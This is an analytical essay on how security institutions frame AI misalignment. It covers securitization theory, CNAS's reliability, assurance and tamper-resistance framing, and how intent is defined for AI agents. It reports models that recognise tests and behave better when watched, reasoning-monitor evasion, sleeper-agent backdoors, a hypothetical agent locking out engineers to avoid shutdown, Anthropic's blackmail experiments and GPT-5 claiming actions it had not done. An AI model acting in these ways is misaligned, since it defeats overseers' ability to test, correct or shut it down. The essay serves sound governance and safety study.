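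Spending on safety does not necessarily solve this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of technology races in which safety investment can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Suppose a new technique cuts a system's chance of failure by a third. If the system's owner responds by deploying one that would otherwise have been twice as risky, the chance of failure ends up a third higher than at the start.

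The same model suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so advocates of speed can reasonably argue that greater capability might improve safety by giving the leading country time to stop and test. This works only if the leader does stop and test, and officials who judge their position solely by the rival's progress will find it hard to justify the delay. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described this pressure when he said he expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote him as a policymaker who knows the accident risks well and still sees how competition could override concern about them.

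Some measures avoid the conflict. Better protection against model theft, for example, keeps a model from a rival without making it more capable. But before recommending the most obvious measure, building more powerful systems faster, an analyst has to know which danger is larger.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

The claim that attention is directed away from misalignment is older than the current debate over AI. HSToday, a homeland security publication, complained that problems of control, which might prove equally or more dangerous, were less prominent in discussions of AI risk than threats from "nefarious actors".

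Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise it in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something that people value. If the audience accepts this, it tolerates measures that it would normally reject, such as secrecy or emergency powers, and the issue has been securitized. For example, a minister might tell parliament that a rival's AI programme threatens the nation's survival, and parliament might approve a secret crash programme without the usual scrutiny. This would count as securitization whether or not the rival's programme was dangerous.

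This definition doesn't require an enemy. But *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) explains that Wæver based the model on how governments had talked about national security since the Second World War. Some scholars wanted to treat poverty and the environment as security issues too. Wæver criticised them for not considering how the "us-and-them" logic of security would affect the politics of those subjects.

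Corry had already described an alternative in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), an article on climate politics. The article contrasts threats, which lead directly to harm, with risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. "Riskification" means treating a danger as a risk, which officials have to manage continually and may never eliminate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a version of this contrast that also includes ordinary politics. The last row below applies it to the military supply agent.

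| | Threat-based security | Risk-based security | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials describe | A direct danger to survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem they can manage and adjust |
| What they plan | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and resilience | The best trade-off with other goals |
| What they can justify | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |
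| What they do about the supply agent | Find out which enemy might take it over | Limit its permissions and train staff to work without it | Weigh its mistakes against the money it saves |

The risk-based approach suits misalignment best, because it lets officials act on weak oversight or rushed testing without first identifying a culprit. But while threats sometimes end, conditions that might one day cause harm are everywhere, so officials can always find another reason for precautions. Hobson and Corry fear that this could spread security measures further than anybody intended. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they think leads towards global surveillance.

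### Rivalry and dangers to all humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, applied securitization theory to dangers that could destroy civilisation. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed making humanity's survival the object of security policy, and warned that treating these dangers as national security issues could make them worse. In his 2023 dissertation, he tried to explain why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against such dangers.

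Sears's answer was great-power rivalry. No world authority can act on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. According to the abstract on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, attempts at joint action fail when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger. Sears thought three things decide which fear prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the domestic groups promoting each fear have, and what political leaders believe. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942-1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968-1972), and AI since 2014.

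Three cases give limited support to a general theory, and the AI case is still unfolding. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations for such failures unconvincing. They look instead at how people think about time, since anyone who warns of extinction is asking people to accept that humanity's time may be finite. The history of biological weapons also complicates Sears's account, because concern for national security helped to produce an agreement that benefited everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that the United States gave up its programme to reduce the risk that such weapons would spread to its adversaries, and that states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards.

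Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both kinds of fear in twenty-five American texts about AI by government bodies, technical experts and the press, marking passages by theme and counting them. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for 10.67 per cent of the marked passages and regulation for 3.34 per cent. The report referred to China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60 per cent for militarization and 20.32 per cent for regulation.

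One result in their tables bears closely on misalignment. Across the texts, the theme of catastrophe coincided with control 41 times and never with militarization, while the theme of adversaries coincided with militarization 18 times. This is roughly what one would expect if people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about enemies were holding separate conversations. The evidence is only suggestive, because "control" is a broad word that could include export controls, and the counts measure what institutions write rather than what they do.

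Most of the technical organisations in the sample presented humanity as what needed protection. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, for instance, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based, although it names no enemy. So people can discuss AI in the most urgent language of security without mentioning a foreign power.

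### How attention would shift

A general suspicion that security institutions prefer to focus on enemies is hard to test. A specific explanation of how attention would shift from misalignment to rivals, theft and misuse is easier to test. Agency mandates, intelligence collection, blame and budgets could each contribute to the shift, and each would leave evidence.

Governments divide security work by mandate. An agency responsible for foreign powers or terrorists will probably see a new technology first as something they might use, and a danger from a domestic company's model may not be any agency's responsibility. The difference between the commission's report and the executive order fits this explanation. But most of the threat-based documents in the sample date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Joe Biden's presidency, so politics could also explain the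 difference. If mandates matter more, agencies with different mandates should describe AI differently under the same president, and each should keep its description when the president changes.

An institution can also recast misalignment as something other than rivalry. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words often appear near each other. European Union texts presented AI mainly as a product to certify, and American texts as a system to optimise. In Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with stability. A European official might therefore neglect misalignment by reducing it to certification paperwork, without considering rivalry with China.

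Intelligence collection could have a similar effect. Foreign intelligence agencies mostly collect information abroad, while much of the best evidence on misalignment is in the test results and incident logs of domestic companies. An assessment based on what the agencies collect could therefore cover a rival's models in much more detail than domestic ones, and its readers might mistake a lack of reports for a lack of danger. Secrecy could make this worse. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security establishments can classify information, restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes and control how others describe the issue. The researchers most likely to recognise misalignment might not have clearance to see the evidence. One could test this explanation by checking whether collection priorities and reporting rules cover failures of a country's own systems.

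An investigator who has found someone to blame may stop looking for other causes. If a hacker tricked the supply agent into sending ammunition to the wrong port, and the agent then falsified its records to hide the mistake, catching the hacker would seem to close the case but would leave the false records unexplained. Crisis exercises can reveal this habit if the organisers give officials an incident of unknown cause, note what they ask first, and see whether they keep searching for an enemy after the evidence points to the system itself.

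Budgets may be the strongest influence of the four. Competing with a rival gives officials a deadline and a simple measure of success, but if an AI system is well aligned, all they can show a finance committee is that no disaster happened. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Companies can use the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they adopted the language of national security when the US government asked for comments on its AI plans. Amazon, for example, told officials that open markets and technological dynamism served both the economy and national security. According to the paper, the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national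 security.

Budget shares can be misleading evidence that other threats have displaced work on misalignment. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on AI security, including $10 million on misalignment. Alarm about a rival then raises the total to $500 million, including $20 million for misalignment. Misalignment's share has fallen from 10 to 4 per cent, but its funding has doubled. It would be misleading to call this displacement unless misalignment would have received more than $20 million without the alarm. A case in which staff, money or computing power moved from misalignment to another security task would be stronger evidence.

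### What security attention can bring

Defenders of threat assessment reply that practitioners know the formulas are rough. The Federation of American Scientists calls the risk formula a rule of thumb, not a literal equation. Its report uses both formulas and still concludes that the growing danger from military AI may lie less in autonomy itself than in a gradual loss of control, understanding and restraint as states compete. That is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by structural risk, so analysts can use the formulas and still see it. However, the Federation is a think tank with time to reflect, and a rule of thumb has the most influence on people in a hurry.

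A national security strategy can also include misalignment from the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses loss of control alongside strategic competition and terrorism, with separate headings for the erosion of control, runaway AI agents and AI systems that speed up their own development. Another section, on competitiveness, covers military strength and domestic chip manufacturing. Readers may find it easier to support chip manufacturing than restraint, but the paper does describe the danger.

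Officials and journalists can also become interested in a threat that has no human villain. Kilian recalls a story from May 2023 about an AI-controlled drone that supposedly attacked its own operator in a US Air Force simulation. The story received heavy coverage before the Air Force explained that it was only a thought experiment. Misalignment can evidently hold people's attention when it makes a dramatic story, but it is harder to interest them in slower dangers such as gradual disempowerment.

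The most practical reply is that security institutions have money, access and a sense of urgency that few other bodies can match. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments may find it easier to begin with their own security agencies than with an international agreement, and that measures adopted for selfish reasons can protect others. A state that fears biological terrorism might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make its neighbours safer too. Officials who fear losing control of a model could also use security powers to inspect it before release.

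It is debatable how much of this requires securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that governments already require companies in ordinary industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals to report tests, and did not have to declare an emergency to do so. They think a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability. They favour managing the risks through normal policy where possible.

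They also argue that the result depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on what it regards as the threat. Loss of control would endanger each country as well as humanity, so a government could act against it for purely national reasons. Security powers may give a government the means to slow and inspect AI development if it mainly fears the AI system, but it may use the same powers to remove the inspectors if it mainly fears that a rival will build the system first.

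## The view that misalignment can be restated in terms defence institutions already use

Some analysts think defence institutions can deal with misalignment through the checks they already make on their own equipment, without treating an AI system as an enemy or declaring an emergency. Engineers test missiles to make sure they hit what the crew aimed at, and security officers check that nobody has sabotaged a radio before it reaches the troops. These analysts therefore describe misalignment in terms of reliability, assurance and tamper-resistance. Misalignment can similarly be described as an insider risk, a term from counter-intelligence.

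*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes one detailed version of this case. It defines misalignment in the usual way, as the pursuit of unintended objectives, and argues that misalignment limits how useful AI can be to armed forces. Until recently, armed forces could do little with AI because the models were not good enough. As models improve, a lack of trust will increasingly limit their use instead. A planning model is more useful if it can reach the command systems, and a cyber model is more useful with access to the open internet, but a commander who cannot predict what a model will do should grant neither kind of access. An official who cares only about staying ahead of China therefore has a reason to fund alignment work.

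CNAS wants officials to treat misalignment as related to general unreliability but separate from it, and does not claim that the existing terms are sufficient. An invented example helps show how much of the problem each of those terms covers.

### A targeting model that looks for nets

An army uses an AI model to find mobile missile launchers in drone photographs and recommend them as targets to an officer. The model is built on a commercial language model that can also read images. In nearly all the training photographs, the launchers are under camouflage nets and the other vehicles are not. The model therefore learns to look for large vehicles under nets, which gives the right answer almost every time. The army then uses it in a region where farmers keep their lorries under shade nets, and it may recommend those lorries as targets.

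CNAS describes a real experiment with the same structure. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralisation, and no one could have detected it from the agent's training record. CNAS's own, more general example is a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things, where greater capability may only make the system better at finding them.

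### Reliability

Defence engineers have long dealt with weapons that did not do what their crews wanted. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let a Scud missile through, and 28 American soldiers died at Dhahran. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. According to CNAS, such incidents drove decades of investment in testing. This has worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace its rules step by step. They cannot do this with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on up to trillions of learned numbers.

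The main American rules on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already use a standard that can be applied to misalignment. Weapons must complete their attacks "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and a weapon that cannot do so must stop or ask the operator. The directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the original 2012 version defined these as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The causes listed there range from malfunctions to jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield.

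Under that definition, an attack on a farmer's lorry is an unintended engagement whether the cause was a broken camera, an enemy decoy or a model that looks for nets. Nobody has to establish what the model was trying to do. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, also require that operators can switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

But officials who think of the fault as unreliability will tend to choose the wrong fix. Suppose the region contains 20 launchers and 200 lorries, all under nets. The first version of the model detects half of the netted vehicles and recommends 10 launchers and 100 lorries. An upgrade detects 90 per cent and recommends 18 launchers and 180 lorries, which adds eight launchers but also endangers 80 more farmers. Sharper image recognition would have reduced the errors if the model had been selecting launchers and had merely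 confused them with lorries in poor light.

The errors of a misaligned system also tend to accumulate, because they all go in the same direction. CNAS contrasts an imperfect logistics algorithm, which wastes some effort, with a misaligned one, which keeps optimising for the wrong thing until it creates a serious weakness. For instance, a supply model that has learned to maximise the number of deliveries might favour short, easy routes every day. The most remote units would slowly run out of ammunition while the delivery figures looked excellent.

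Commanders' intentions can be hard to specify, too. Engineers can check the time limits and geographic areas that the directive mentions, but CNAS worries about systems trained for tactical success without regard for escalation, and no commander can list in advance every strike that might widen a war. Commercial developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas a military model may have to withhold information, deceive an enemy and assist in killing, but only with approval from someone authorised to give it.

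Directive 3000.09 also covers only weapon systems, so it excludes the supply model, along with cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It is less clear whether the directive covers a model that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that links the detection of a target to the strike as a weapon system in its own right. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

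### Assurance

Assurance is how an institution justifies its confidence that a system will behave as required. In defence, much of this work is called test, evaluation, verification and validation. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that verification checks whether a system meets its safety specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in real conditions without unacceptable risk. Engineers may present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting.

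For the targeting model, a safety case might claim that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 will be a civilian vehicle in this region. By a standard statistical rule, about 3,000 independent trials without an error would support that claim with 95 per cent confidence. Because the claim specifies the region, testers would have to photograph local vehicles. They would probably come across the shade nets, and the model would fail testing before it reached the army. Ordinary testing can therefore catch some misalignment if testers include the situations in which the intended and learned objectives differ.

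The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way on the test range and in the field. Evidence from 2025 makes this doubtful for language models. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be being tested, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

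Suppose that training rewarded the targeting model for reports that reviewers approved, and that the model learned to be careful only when somebody was likely to check. It recognises 80 per cent of the trials as tests, perhaps because the launchers are made of plywood, and makes no errors in them. In the other 20 per cent it errs 5 per cent of the time. The testers will measure an error rate of 0.2 × 5 = 1 per cent, but the rate in the field, where nothing looks like a test, will be 5 per cent. Running more trials of the same kind would measure the 1 per cent rate more precisely but would not reveal the 5 per cent rate.

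Inspection can also change what developers produce. If an inspector rejects cracked engine parts, the manufacturer has a reason to make fewer of them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors sometimes catch a plan to deceive in that reasoning. CNAS warns that if procurement officials reject every model whose reasoning contains such a plan, developers have an incentive to train the models until the plans no longer appear in writing, which may hide the problem without removing it.

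Testing in the field can also mislead if the system being tested helps measure the results. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay published by the National Defense University, describes commanders who judge their operations through the same data systems that guided the decisions. If the army lets the upgraded targeting model assess the damage as well, it could report 198 launchers destroyed in a region that had 20. Annett and Giordano recommend continuous checks against conditions on the ground, but recognise that an army in a hurry would be tempted to skip them because they use up some of the time that the AI saves.

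### Tamper-resistance

Defence institutions already consider that an enemy may have interfered with their equipment. Directive 3000.09 calls for protection against tampering and cyberattack, and for designs that withstand spoofing. The equivalent threat to an AI model is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. An enemy who added altered photographs to the training data might teach the targeting model to ignore any launcher with a white stripe on its roof.

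Anthropic researchers have shown how hard such behaviour can be to remove. They trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved normally until they met a trigger. According to CNAS, the models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived further safety training, including training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Because the researchers planted the backdoors, the experiment shows that hidden behaviour can persist, but not that it arises by itself. CNAS cites other Anthropic research as evidence that it can. In that research, models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks became more inclined to deceive and sabotage in general. Standard safety training made them look aligned on familiar kinds of prompt, but they remained misaligned on other tasks.

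CNAS thinks that many of the same tools will detect and limit both problems, and that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. For example, the targeting model overlooks launchers parked in the open because it looks for nets. An officer who notices that it keeps missing launchers can't tell at first whether an enemy poisoned the training data or the army chose its photographs badly. In either case, it would help to examine the training data, compare the model's recommendations with those of an unrelated model, and stop the targeting model from firing anything by itself.

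Other defences work only against tampering. A digital signature can prove that the model is exactly the one the developer delivered, but if the fault arose in training, the delivered model already has it. Restoring the original copy would restore the fault too.

An enemy may still exploit a fault it did not create. If it discovers that the model identifies launchers by their nets, it can park its launchers in the open and drape nets over buses. A security officer therefore has good reason to care about misalignment even when nobody has tampered with the model. In the risk formula, the fault is a vulnerability and the enemy is the threat. But this description only fits cases in which there is an enemy, and the farmers would be in danger even without one.

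### What CNAS would have agencies do

Several of CNAS's recommendations are meant to make up for what the translations lose. To deal with models that recognise tests, it recommends evaluation environments that realistically imitate national security systems, as cyber ranges imitate computer networks. It also recommends exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, acts as a misaligned model. The team would get the same access as the model, perhaps to email or code repositories, and look for ways to do harm that the safeguards would miss.

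CNAS suggests addressing faults that arise in training with cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove facts about its training data and processes without revealing trade secrets. It admits that the most important properties are still difficult to verify. Agencies with sensitive uses should also consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another.

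The benefit depends on how independent the models are. If two targeting models each miss 10 per cent of dangerous errors and their failures are unrelated, only 1 per cent of those errors will be missed by both. But if the army gave both developers the same photographs of netted launchers, both models may have learned to look for nets, and the share missed by both could be close to 10 per cent.

CNAS is most concerned about two uses in which a failure might be irreversible. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers. A model that helps develop other AI systems might pass its faults on to its successors. CNAS therefore also wants the government to hire alignment specialists, pay for research that companies neglect, and use outside evaluators as well as its own.

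### The words the Pentagon uses and the work it funds

Official vocabulary has moved some way towards this view. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which requires AI systems in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its definitions are broad enough to cover much of what AI researchers mean by alignment and control.

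| Term | Definition in the memorandum, abridged | Applied to the targeting model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | It finds launchers in the conditions for which the army bought it |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It still finds them where farmers use nets |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Developers can make it look for launchers instead of nets |
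| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system and take corrective action | Officers notice the bad recommendations and can stop them |

Steerability comes closest to alignment, because it concerns the objectives a system pursues as well as its results. But it is an ability of the developers, who may be able to steer a model and still steer it badly or not notice that they need to.

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS takes this to be about AI systems, but the strategy does not define "alignment", and in a passage about the speed of deployment the word could conceivably mean agreement between offices. The department's AI lexicon defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent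 human preferences or values, which is wider than CNAS's definition and harder to test.

The strategy lists test, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. A month is a short time to build a safety case, and a newer model may arrive before testers have learned much about the last one.

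The Department of the Air Force (2026) followed in April with a promise to "modernize assurance". It wants testers to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision" instead of completing an exhaustive checklist, and is shifting its data and AI board's focus from managing risk to removing barriers. It still intends to keep testing systems after they enter service and to match scrutiny to the mission's risk. Continuous testing would suit AI models well if the testers have the authority to withdraw a model.

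Spending is a better guide to priorities than vocabulary, and the evidence on spending is mixed. The Department of War's seven leading AI projects include AI agents for battle management, chatbots for three million staff, and a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. None of the published descriptions makes assurance the main purpose, though a project on simulation could help testers. The White House memorandum orders a roadmap that includes an AI test range, but the range depends on Congress for its funding. The memorandum also directs agencies to give priority to research on the four qualities in the table. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

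Congress has been more interested in testing. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways to assess AI models, and requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards before they buy them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would make the shrinking test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, where officials could record an incident without first deciding whether an enemy, a fault or a misaligned objective had caused it.

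In its firmest demand on suppliers, the memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The rule guards against suppliers as well as adversaries, so a developer that discovered a misaligned objective in its own model would need the government's approval before materially changing the model.

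The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which says that people routinely confuse the competing definitions of an autonomous weapon.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that borrowing terms between the two fields has already done damage. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups took terms from safety engineering and changed their meanings, which helped AI systems enter military use without meeting the standards required of other military equipment.

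In the safety engineering that grew up around nuclear power and weapons, society decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and pioneered this kind of analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers express similar limits for equipment as safety integrity levels. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. By the same statistical rule as before, showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

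Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the AI companies' safety frameworks. A developer may promise to show that its model will not try to undermine safety measures, without giving a probability or defining "undermine". They also criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set targets, which in effect lets the developer decide how many deaths are acceptable. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has set.

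They object to the concept of alignment for a related reason. Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, while safety concerns the harm it may cause in a particular setting. They would ask how often the targeting model recommends a civilian vehicle as a target in this region, and whether that rate is tolerable. They regard talk of a model's autonomy and intent as unverifiable speculation that distracts from ordinary failures.

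The Air Force's strategy, which came out a year after their paper, supports their prediction that the military would settle for less evidence. It gives weaker support to their explanation, because generals and ministers were impatient with testing long before anyone worried about alignment. The Air Force justified faster testing by competition with adversaries, one of the two reasons the paper had identified, but it did not appeal to existential risk or use the AI companies' definition of a safety case.

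A translator can accept most of the criticism and still reply that counting failures is not enough when a system may behave differently under test. A model that recognised the test range could complete all 30,000 trials without an error and then fail in the field. There is also evidence of deception outside contrived experiments. CNAS notes that when OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, the model sometimes made up citations or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user.

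CNAS also agrees with the critics more than the dispute suggests. It wants government evaluations that do not rely solely on developers' claims. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that "red-teaming" has come to mean getting a model to give harmful answers, when in computer security it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. CNAS's proposed exercises, in which people play the misaligned model, are red-teaming in the older sense. But CNAS does not propose a maximum failure rate, so an agency could follow all its recommendations and still use the targeting model in war, whatever its error rate.

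## Whether a misaligned AI has intent

"Intent" has at least three meanings, and analysts can test an AI model for one of them. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss talk of a model's intent as unverifiable speculation, which is fair for some uses of the word.

Intent can mean a conscious wish to do harm, a goal that explains what somebody has done and predicts what they will do next, or hostility towards a particular victim. Human enemies usually have all three, so analysts have rarely had to separate them. A machine can easily have one without the others. The goal of checkmate explains and predicts a chess program's moves, but few people think the program consciously wishes for anything, and it is not hostile to its opponent.

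To assess a threat, defenders mainly need to know a system's goal in the predictive sense, meaning what it will try to do and whether it will try again after failing. Consciousness may matter for blame, or for how people ought to treat the system, but two systems that always behave identically require the same defences even if only one is conscious. Hostility helps analysts predict who the victim will be. If the system is not hostile, they can ask who could stop it from reaching its goal. If it has an off switch, that will often be its own operators.

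### Predicting a system by its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of goals as a means of prediction in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to calculate from the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that the thing works as designed, which is how people who don't understand an alarm clock's circuits know that it will ring at seven. The intentional stance is to work out what the thing ought to believe and want in its situation, and to expect it to act rationally. For example, a player who has never seen a chess program's code can predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

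For Dennett, if attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have them. Many philosophers think this standard is too easy to meet. Saying that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees predicts nothing that a description of its switch would not. Attributing goals is more useful for an AI agent that keeps finding new ways to reach the same result.

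### A definition that analysts can test

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention for AI agents in a way that leaves consciousness out. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would put away the watering can, so she intends the growth. More formally, an agent that chose action A over action B intended outcome O if:

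value to the agent of A ≤ value to the agent of B, if O happened anyway

When an agent has several reasons, O can be a set of outcomes, but it must be the smallest set that satisfies the condition. This excludes by-products, such as the newsletter that a charity sends to its donors.

An invented example shows how the definition treats different kinds of harm. An AI agent runs a military fuel network and values only completed deliveries. Engineers plan to shut it down for maintenance, which would cut deliveries from 100 to 80. If the agent locks the engineers out of the control system, it loses one delivery and completes 99. It knows that a neglected pump will then leak fuel into a river, but not that the lock will also trap a repair crew in a tunnel.

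| Harm | Deliveries if the agent did nothing and this harm happened anyway | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers lose access | 100, which is better than 99 | Intended, as a means |
| Fuel leaks into the river | 80, which is worse than 99 | Unintended, a foreseen side effect |
| The crew is trapped | 80, which is worse than 99 | Unintended, an accident |

The definition counts both the pollution of the river and the accident to the crew as unintended. Lawyers sometimes use a wider notion, indirect intent, that includes side effects the agent was almost certain to cause. A threat analyst has reason to use it too, because the agent would pollute the river again whenever it faced the same choice. Because the agent values only deliveries, telling it about the crew would make the accident a foreseen side effect but would not protect them.

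Analysts usually cannot see what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test in which they bring about the outcome the agent may have intended and see whether it changes course. The game-playing agent that had learned to run to the end of its obstacle course still did so when researchers put the coin in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. When a user told OpenAI's GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. After the user said an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

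The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More probably, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence named the explosive and so revealed what the instructions were for. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches their original definition for an agent that always makes the best choice when circumstances change, but they admit it is unclear how well language models fit that description.

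### Why systems with different goals might resist interference

Locking out the engineers is an instrumental goal, like staying switched on is for the coffee-fetching robot in an example from Ward and colleagues. A robot that proves theorems would also need to stay on, though it would not need coffee beans.

The incentive to resist interruption depends on how likely an interruption is and how much it would lower the agent's chance of finishing its task. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing if it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance if operators interrupt it, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of an interruption. Preventing interruptions would raise its overall chance of success by 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percentage points. An agent that cares only about its task, whether that is making coffee or moving ammunition, should resist if the effort of resisting lowers its chance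 of success by less than that.

The argument that an agent has reason to resist interruption fails if the agent doesn't plan ahead or doesn't know that operators might interrupt it. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its score. Engineers could try to remove either condition, by keeping the off switch out of the agent's reach or by scoring interrupted tasks as highly as finished ones. Some formal arguments that agents with different goals would converge on resisting interruption average over all theoretically possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. The theory gives engineers good reason to look for resistance, but they need experiments to find out how much a particular model resists.

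### What the experiments have found

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model managed email at a fictional company and had instructions to advance American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

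A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised this and similar research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They pointed out that the blackmail study itself describes its scenario as blocking other ways of reaching the goal and putting the model under strong pressure. The study therefore showed that the models can blackmail, but provided much less evidence about how likely they are to do so in an ordinary office.

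Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with ape language research is mostly about missing controls. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing alarming results with a harmless story. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as much as between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown experiment may show only that models handle conflicting instructions badly.

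They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster does not show how the actor behaves at home. That is a good reason not to infer a lasting character from one scenario. But unlike an actor on set, a model with access to a real email account could do real harm while playing a part, for example by blackmailing an executive. Analysts most need to know how often ordinary work would prompt such a performance.

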